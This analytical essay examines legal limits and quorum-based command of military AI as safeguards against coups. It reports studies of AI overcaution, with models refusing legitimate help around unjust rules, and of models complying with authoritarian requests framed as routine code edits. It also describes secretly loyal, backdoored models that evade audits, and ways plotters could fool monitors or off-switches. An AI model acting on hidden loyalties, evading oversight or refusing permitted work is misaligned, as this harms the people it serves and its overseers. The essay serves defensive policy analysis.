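A law passed by Congress would resolve the complaint that unelected executives are setting limits on the military. Congress already sets rules for the armed forces, including the 1878 ban on using them for law enforcement. Amodei is not accountable to voters, and a future head of Anthropic could drop the company's contract limits to win a contract. The company had already given up most of its other restrictions within a few months of the Department's demand.

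A law would also bind every supplier. The Department could avoid Anthropic's bans by buying another model, so the bans did little to hinder it or to protect Americans. If Congress banned mass surveillance with AI, an official who wanted to spy on the president's opponents couldn't get around the ban by changing suppliers. Such a ban would do little to weaken the US against foreign enemies as long as it didn't restrict foreign intelligence.

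A law against autonomous weapons would hamper the military much more than Anthropic's contract limits, because the military couldn't avoid it by switching suppliers. Wherever an enemy jammed the communications link, weapons couldn't receive the live human approval they needed to fire.

Congress should therefore treat the two bans differently. It should write the surveillance ban into law, since that ban protects people at home and barely affects fighting abroad. For weapons, it could require each model to pass published tests before it controls lethal force. That would address Amodei's worry about reliability and still let the military use models that pass. Tests wouldn't address his fear that a government might turn reliable weapons on its own people, which calls for a separate limit on their use at home.

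Suppliers would still have a role, because they know better than legislators how their models fail. Anthropic could report those failures to the officials who run the tests without having a say over particular operations. According to The Vanguard USA, a Senate bill covers incident reporting by large Pentagon AI suppliers, which might provide some of this information.

Exceptions would be easier to defend too. An on-call judge could approve an urgent search of Americans' data, much as the surveillance court now approves individual orders. The judge would be no faster than an Anthropic executive reached by phone, but would have a public duty and no commercial interest in the decision. Inspectors with access to the Department's logs could also find violations that Anthropic could not see.

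A legal limit isn't enough if the executive ignores it or reads it narrowly, as the government did with the War Powers Resolution during the boat strikes. Someone would still have to build the limit into the software or check how officials used it. Under the D.C. Circuit's ruling, a supplier that did either on its own initiative would take a large risk, because the majority considered what a supplier does to its product, not why. A company that trained its model to refuse orders from a mutinous colonel, without the Department's agreement, could face the same exclusion as Anthropic. For now, companies have good reason to build authorization checks into military AI only if the Department asks for them or Congress requires them.

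## Proposals to share control of military AI among several officials

Anthropic's contract limited what the Pentagon could do with Claude but not who could give the orders. Some researchers instead want a safeguard that would let a government use military AI against a foreign enemy in any way it chose, but would stop anyone from commanding a large part of that AI alone.

Human armies already have a similar check, because officers can refuse orders. When South Korea's president declared martial law in December 2024, various commanders did so, which probably prevented a greater catastrophe, according to Forethought's *Policy ideas to ensure responsible government deployment of AI*, a follow-up to its report on coups. Military AI that obeyed one person would remove this check. Requiring a group of officials to authorize its orders would mean that anyone who wanted to seize power would still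 need to win other people's support.

### Two ways to divide command

The original report from Forethought proposes that no single person should control enough military AI to stage a coup. One option is separate commands, which would keep the present hierarchy. Each junior officer would control a small group of machines, and a general could reach the whole force only through those officers. Another option is a quorum, which would let the machines act as one large force but require several senior officials to approve an order before it took effect. Larger changes in strategy could need more approvals, and a court might be able to veto an unlawful order.

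Suppose ten officers each command a tenth of a drone force, and each has a 5 percent chance of joining a coup. If the plotters need three tenths of the force, the chance that enough officers join is about 1 percent. If one tenth is enough, the chance is 40 percent. Since a few battalions can be enough for a coup, each officer's share would have to be very small.

Splitting a force into small groups under separate officers makes it harder to use in a war. One system could shift hundreds of drones along a front in minutes, but the move would take longer if ten officers each had to pass on the order. Separate commands do cope well with losses, since if an attack kills half the officers, the other half can keep fighting. Requiring a quorum of officials to approve orders keeps the force together, but none of it can move if too few of them respond.

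The court's veto could slow the force a great deal if the machines must wait for a judge, because she becomes another official who has to approve. If the machines can start at once and she can only recall them, the veto causes no delay, but they may occupy the parliament before she has reviewed the case.

Forethought warns that overly cautious rules could greatly reduce productivity, which would make them harder to introduce and easier for someone seeking power to remove. The follow-up says that some rules may slow adoption, and that "protecting democracy only matters if the democracy survives foreign competition". Its proposals for autonomous weapons include limiting how much force one person may command, requiring approval by several people, and geofencing, which stops a weapon from working outside a mapped area. It recommends that Congress put such rules into the annual defense or intelligence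 bills, because the Pentagon could withdraw its directive on autonomous weapons at any time.

In the United States, a quorum could conflict with the president's role as commander in chief. A quorum of generals below him would fit the chain of command that Trump wants military AI to respect, but it couldn't stop him. If Congress gave other officials the power to block his orders, he would probably argue that Congress had taken away some of his constitutional authority. Congress might have a better case if it used its control of spending to pay only for drones whose software requires several signatures for certain changes.

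### How many officials should have to agree

People often assume that a rule requiring more approvals must make a force less ready. That depends on how many officials are entitled to approve. Suppose staff can reach any given official with probability 0.9 in peacetime and 0.5 during an attack, and that each official has a 0.05 chance of being disloyal. If these chances are independent, the probability that at least $k$ of $n$ officials are reachable, or disloyal, is

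$$P = \sum_{i=k}^{n} \binom{n}{i} p^i (1-p)^{n-i}$$

where $p$ is the chance for one official. For two of five during an attack, there are 32 equally likely combinations of who answers and who doesn't. Nobody answers in one of them, and only one person answers in five. The other 26 give a quorum, which is 81 percent.

| Who must approve | Enough reachable in peace | Enough reachable under attack | Enough disloyal for a coup |
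|---|---|---|---|
| A single commander | 90% | 50% | 5% |
| Three of three | 72.9% | 12.5% | 0.01% |
| Three of five | 99.1% | 50% | 0.12% |
| Two of five | 99.95% | 81% | 2.3% |
| Any one of five | 99.999% | 97% | 23% |

Requiring all three of three officials to approve the use of force protects a state very well against a coup, but the state could use its force only one time in eight during an attack. Requiring three of five keeps force as available under attack as it is with a single commander, and is about 43 times safer against a coup. Requiring two of five is better than a single commander on every measure. A state that switched to it would be harder to take over and to paralyze, so the check would be a net benefit before counting the money or time it takes.

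The improvement comes from having more officials who can approve than approvals required. Requiring another approval lowers all three percentages, while authorizing another official to give approval raises them. If any one of five officials can act alone, the spare officials serve only to improve readiness, much as predelegation of nuclear weapons did, and the risk of a coup rises to almost one in four.

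Disloyal officials can also do damage by refusing to approve a valid order, perhaps because a foreign enemy has bribed them. If all three of three officials must approve, one traitor can block an order, and there is a 14 percent chance that at least one of them is a traitor. Blocking an order takes three traitors under the three-of-five rule and four under two of five, so an enemy would find it easier to bribe the single commander.

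### When officials fail together

These figures hold only if the officials' fates are independent, and an enemy will try to prevent that. If all five work in the same bunker, one missile can kill them all. If each official still has a 50 percent chance of being reachable, but they all survive or die together, every rule in the table gives 50 percent. If their fates are linked in half of all attacks and independent in the other half, the two-of-five rule gives 66 percent.

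Officials' disloyalty is linked in the same way. A president who appoints all five officials can choose five friends. If the five always act together, the chance of a coup is 5 percent whatever the quorum, so requiring more signatures doesn't lower the risk. If they act together half the time and independently otherwise, requiring three of five signatures gives a 2.6 percent chance, about half the risk with a single commander but more than twenty times the figure in the table.

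A state can keep the officials in different places, on different communication networks, and draw them from different institutions. This protects against both missiles and conspiracies, since officials who rarely meet will find it harder to plot together. But officials from rival institutions may also leak war plans or withhold approval to win a political dispute. The protection is also lost if the president can quickly replace several of them, so any change to the list of officials should require approval from a quorum of those already on it.

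Reaching a second person takes time even if nobody is attacking. Suppose the time it takes to reach an official follows an exponential distribution with an average of ten minutes. One of the five gives the order, and staff call the other four at once. On average, the first answers after two and a half minutes and the second after nearly six. If the rule instead named one particular colleague, the average wait would be ten minutes. Each official also needs time to understand what he is approving. A six-minute delay is negligible when planning an offensive but far too long for a battery that has fifteen seconds to stop a drone.

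### Commissars in the Red Army

The Soviet army required a second signature on military orders on a large scale. After 1917 the Bolsheviks needed experienced officers and took on tens of thousands from the tsar's army, but didn't trust them. From 1918 they attached a political commissar to each important commander, and an order was invalid without the commissar's signature.

Under the original rules, a commissar who signed an order vouched only that it had no counterrevolutionary purpose. If he thought the order was militarily foolish, he was supposed to let it through and complain to his superiors. The arrangement strengthened the Bolsheviks because it let them use officers they would otherwise have had to dismiss in the middle of a civil war. Codes on nuclear weapons later strengthened the American army in a similar way, by letting it place weapons nearer the front.

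The Red Army moved to single command in the mid-1920s, returned to dual command with commissars in 1937 during Stalin's purge of the officers, and dropped it again in August 1940 after heavy losses in the war against Finland. Stalin restored it in July 1941, a few weeks after Germany invaded. He ended it for good on 9 October 1942, and the commissars became deputies to the commanders.

Historians generally think that requiring commissars to co-sign commanders' orders hurt the Soviet army in battle. A commander might have to argue with a man who had little military training but could report him to the secret police. Officers became reluctant to take the initiative, and it was often unclear who was responsible for a decision. The most notorious case is the defeat at Kerch, in Crimea, in May 1942. Stalin had sent Lev Mekhlis, the head of the army's political administration, as his representative.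 Mekhlis bullied the front commander and meddled in his plans, and the Germans then routed three Soviet armies. But Mekhlis had far more power than an ordinary commissar, so Kerch is better evidence of the danger of a dictator's favorite taking over than of the harm done by waiting for a signature.

The dates fit poorly with the idea that dual command decided campaigns. The Germans encircled much of the Soviet army's Western Front around Minsk in the first weeks of the invasion, when commanders had sole authority. The army held Moscow in December 1941 with commissars in place, and was already planning the Stalingrad counteroffensive when dual command ended.

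Other causes probably contributed much more to the Red Army's defeats than the commissars did. Stalin had purged tens of thousands of officers, expanded the army very quickly, ignored warnings of the invasion and forbidden retreats that might have saved whole armies. He also brought the commissars back because the army was losing, so commissars and defeat are linked partly because defeat led to the commissars' return.

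The political scientist Timothy Colton later argued that commissars and commanders worked together more often than they clashed. That would make sense, since both could be shot for a defeat. If he is right, the second signature delayed orders less than you would expect from the rules, but it was also a weaker defense against a plot.

Dual command is close to the worst available design to use as a precedent for AI. Both the commander and the commissar had to approve orders, routine as well as unusual, and nobody could stand in for either of them. The commissar was easy to find, however, because he lived beside the commander. The episode is therefore a reason to avoid requiring a countersignature on every order, but it provides little evidence about a quorum of three in five that meets a few times a year.

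### A rival with checks of its own

China's army still pairs commanders with political officers, who usually hold equal rank. Both sit on a Communist Party committee that makes important decisions collectively, while the commander leads military operations. In an emergency, officers may act first and report to the committee afterwards.

An American quorum would therefore not necessarily be a handicap relative to China, which has also accepted some friction for the sake of control. It's hard to know how much pairing commanders with political officers would slow Chinese units, because China hasn't fought a major war since 1979. The comparison could also change quickly, because political officers exist to keep the army loyal to the Party, and Chinese leaders might decide that an obedient machine doesn't need them. Chinese units would then be faster, while a democracy that wanted protection from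 its own leaders would still need its quorum.

Rivals might also find shared control reassuring. In *Demonstrating Restraint*, Patell and Guest (2026) consider the risk that countries might attack first if they fear that the United States will use advanced AI to threaten their survival. The United States could lower that risk by committing itself credibly to restraint. One difficulty they raise is that a country's intentions change when its leaders do. A quorum would make policy depend less on one person, which should help a little. But foreign governments would have to trust a system whose details the Pentagon would keep secret, and five officials could still agree to start an aggressive war.

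A rival might instead gamble that the group will hesitate, but the quorum figures give some reason to doubt that this would work. If the group has five well-dispersed members, the rival has to cut off four of them to stop a two-of-five quorum, whereas killing one commander used to be enough.

### Every order, or only unusual ones

How often the officials have to meet matters more than how many of them there are. If a force receives 1,000 orders a day and two officials each spend two minutes on every order, the reviews take about 67 hours a day, which is full-time work for more than eight people. The two officials would either delay military operations or start approving orders without reading them, which could let a plotter get his own order approved.

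A better rule would let one commander direct ordinary fighting and require a quorum only for actions that a coup would need. The commander could attack any foreign target in his sector at any time without anyone else's approval. Forethought makes a related suggestion, that larger strategic changes should need more people to approve them. Three changes seem especially important to put under a quorum.

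| Change that needs a quorum | What a plotter would gain | When a war might need it quickly |
|---|---|---|
| Moving many machines to the capital | Enough force to seize the government | The enemy lands near the capital |
| Issuing new command keys | Control without the loyal officers | Officers die and successors need keys |
| Retraining or replacing the AI | A machine that has lost its limits | The enemy finds a way to fool it |

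Requiring several officials to approve every order would very likely slow a war. The delay should be rare if they only have to approve changes such as sending drones home, because an army fighting abroad has little reason to do that. There are exceptions, though, and they tend to arise in the worst crises.

Issuing new keys is the hardest case, because an enemy strike that kills twenty officers creates twenty urgent requests while making the approving officials hard to reach. The quorum could approve successors in advance by signing a monthly list of three deputies for every commander. A deputy's key would start working once the people above him had stopped responding for an hour. A plotter could exploit this by locking up the commander, but only if one of the deputies was already on his side.

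Software also changes fast in a war. Ukrainian and Russian engineers keep modifying their drones to get around each other's jamming, and a quorum that had to study every update would fall behind. An engineer could change a radio setting alone, but an update that altered whose orders the drones follow, or what they may do at home, would need the quorum's approval. It won't always be obvious which kind of update a change is, because a neural network has no separate part that determines whose orders it follows, and retraining it to recognize a new tank could change other behavior by accident or on purpose.

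The rule must also cover small movements that add up to a large one. A plotter who needs approval to move 400 drones could move 40 a night for ten nights. He could also leave the capital's garrison in place and send every loyal unit to a distant border. The software would therefore have to add up all movements toward and away from the capital over several weeks, and commanders with honest reasons for moving forces would sometimes have to stop and explain them.

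### A coup that looks like a war

Honest officials can still approve orders that help a coup if someone lies to them. In one Forethought scenario, a head of state launches a devastating cyberattack on his own country's infrastructure, which people blame on a foreign power, and uses it to claim emergency powers. Forethought also warns that military leaders could use AI to craft justifications that persuade military AI systems to support them.

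A quorum protects less against forged intelligence than its size suggests, because five loyal officials who read the same forged report will probably all believe it. Forgery would be harder if the officials got their facts from different agencies, perhaps including one whose staff answer to the legislature. But independent checking takes hours, and a real attack leaves less time than that.

The rule works better if it depends on what the machines will do, regardless of the reason given. Moving 400 drones to the capital would need three approvals whether the stated purpose was a parade or an invasion. A plotter would then have to convince three people instead of a machine that is easy to persuade.

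Suppose enemy paratroopers land at the capital's airport at three in the morning. A permanent garrison of sixty drones in the capital can fight them at once. The commander wants another 400 from a base 130 kilometers away. The software lets these take off immediately, but they can't come within 50 kilometers of the capital without three approvals. At 120 kilometers an hour, they take forty minutes to reach that line, and staff need about six minutes to find two more officials. The check causes no delay if the approvals arrive before the drones reach the line; otherwise the drones circle or land.

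Under attack, however, at least three of the five officials can be reached only half the time. Adding people is safer than letting two officials decide in an emergency, because a plotter could create that emergency by arresting the others. With five alternates, any three of the ten could approve. The chance of reaching enough of them under attack rises from 50 to 95 percent. The chance that at least three are disloyal also rises, from 0.12 to about 1.2 percent, but remains well below the 5 percent chance that a single commander is disloyal.

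The approval could also expire after twelve hours unless the officials renew it, which gives them time to discover a lie, though a quick coup might be over by then. The most useful addition is probably a limit on domestic use with a narrow exception for invasions, so that the drones could fight aircraft and armored vehicles but not surround the parliament. Forethought tentatively suggests going further and leaving any human insurrection at home to the human army.

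These proposals would not stop a plotter who fools everyone with a forgery and fields a fake enemy force with real armored vehicles. But that would take a much bigger plot than one that needs only a convincing written order.

### Would the AI refuse by itself?

If military AI could recognize a coup and refuse to join, as law-following AI is supposed to, a state might need fewer officials to approve its use. Tests published in 2026 suggest that current models are far from reliable enough to replace approval by several officials.

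*PowerBench* (Martorell, Brau and colleagues, 2026) tested 24 American and Chinese models on hundreds of requests for help with gaining power or taking it from others. On average, the models refused 23.6 percent of requests to gain power by taking it from somebody else. They refused 13.8 percent when the victim was an individual and 41.3 percent when it was a whole society. The models seem to treat larger seizures of power as more serious, but they still gave some help with most of the largest ones. These were ordinary requests for advice, made with the models' reasoning switched off, so the rates wouldn't apply directly to an order to surround a parliament.

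The wording of a request also strongly affects whether models comply. In March 2026, Hall's *The Dictatorship Eval* tested five leading models on 138 authoritarian scenarios. Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4 resisted every direct request, while DeepSeek's model complied with nearly 80 percent of them. When similar work was presented as a small change to existing code, all five complied almost every time, even though the code plainly served an authoritarian purpose. One model fixed a bug in a social credit database without asking what the database was for. A coup run through military AI would also consist largely of routine technical tasks, such as updating a list of keys.

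In *What a Model Refuses, a State Fears*, Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026) tested ten models on political requests and found that the models that refused most often were not the hardest to trick. Chinese-developed models were much more likely to refuse the same request when it concerned China. They also resisted helping people organize, even in support of the government. That kind of refusal would hinder citizens who wanted to protest against a coup.

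Pattison and Manuali (2026), in *Blind Refusal*, found a related problem. They asked 18 model configurations for help getting around rules that were unjust, absurd, imposed by an illegitimate authority, or subject to justified exceptions. The models refused 75.4 percent of the time, often after acknowledging the reasons against the rule. A general who had just taken power could issue his own rules, and a model that refuses in this way might help him enforce them.

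Training models to refuse seizures of power could also weaken a state abroad, because defeating a foreign army is a way of taking power from another society. In PowerBench, the odds that a model refused were about 16 percent lower when someone else wanted to take power from the United States than when an American wanted to take it from others. The raw gaps were small, at most 1.7 percentage points in the main comparisons between the American and Chinese sides, and models from both countries showed the same tendency. Martorell and colleagues also found that the odds of refusal roughly doubled when the user said it was an AI agent, which could cause unwanted refusals in an army where one AI system passes tasks to another. A designer who wants protection against coups without these side effects would have to train the model to refuse seizures of power at home, and then test whether the refusals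 are limited to those cases.

Results for public models may not apply to military ones. Under Anthropic's published constitution, Claude should refuse to help concentrate power illegitimately, even if Anthropic asks. But *Corporations Constitute Intelligence* (2026) points out that Anthropic told TIME its models for the US military would not necessarily be trained on the same document. The public does not know how those models would respond, and most of Congress may not know either.

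### Machines with another master

Requiring several officials to approve orders to a military AI does not help if the AI is secretly loyal to someone else. Forethought worries most about leaders of AI companies, who could build a hidden loyalty into one model and have that model pass it on to its successors. By the time the Pentagon inspects a drone, the loyalty might have passed through several generations of models.

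The first experiments on finding such loyalties are discouraging. In *Narrow Secret Loyalty Dodges Black-Box Audits*, Lamerton and Roger (2026) trained three sizes of a small open model to encourage users to act on extreme views that would benefit one politician, and to behave normally otherwise. The behavior appeared in about 70 percent of the conversations meant to trigger it and almost never in others. Auditors who could only question or otherwise prompt the models found nothing unless they already knew the politician's name, and even then the best method exposed the loyalty in just 17 percent of attempts.

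A second AI model that read the training data did much better. It picked out harmful examples even when they were a small share of the data, though less precisely as that share fell. An army may therefore learn less from testing a finished model than from inspecting how the supplier made it. This inspection costs money and might upset some suppliers, but it happens before purchase and so causes no delay in battle. The experiment used modest models that only gave advice, and a more capable model might hide its loyalty better.

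Forethought also wants AI systems to refuse to help anyone insert a secret loyalty, and wants several independent suppliers of military AI so that no single one could subvert enough machines for a coup. For this to work, the suppliers also have to use AI from different laboratories to write their software.

Using several suppliers can make a force harder for a foreign enemy to defeat, because a trick or software flaw that stops one company's drones may not stop another's. It also complicates training, repair and coordination. The disadvantage is greatest when one laboratory is far ahead, because part of the force must then fight with worse AI. Forethought thinks secret loyalties are also most dangerous in that situation, because nobody outside that laboratory would have the skill to find them.

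Its last safeguard is a remote off-switch that humans control and that does not depend on the AI's judgment. Of all these proposals, it would be the most valuable to a foreign enemy, because anyone who stole the code could shut down the entire force on the first day of a war. Requiring a quorum to press the switch would help against thieves and traitors, but plotters could still jam the signal. If the machines instead shut down whenever they lost contact, a foreign enemy could disable them by jamming the signal.

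A state could reduce the danger by giving each part of the force its own remote shutoff switch and code, so that an enemy who stole one code could stop only some of the drones. It could put the most dependable switches on the units stationed near the capital. The units at the front, which are the least useful for a coup and the most exposed to jamming, could go without a switch and rely on orders that expire.
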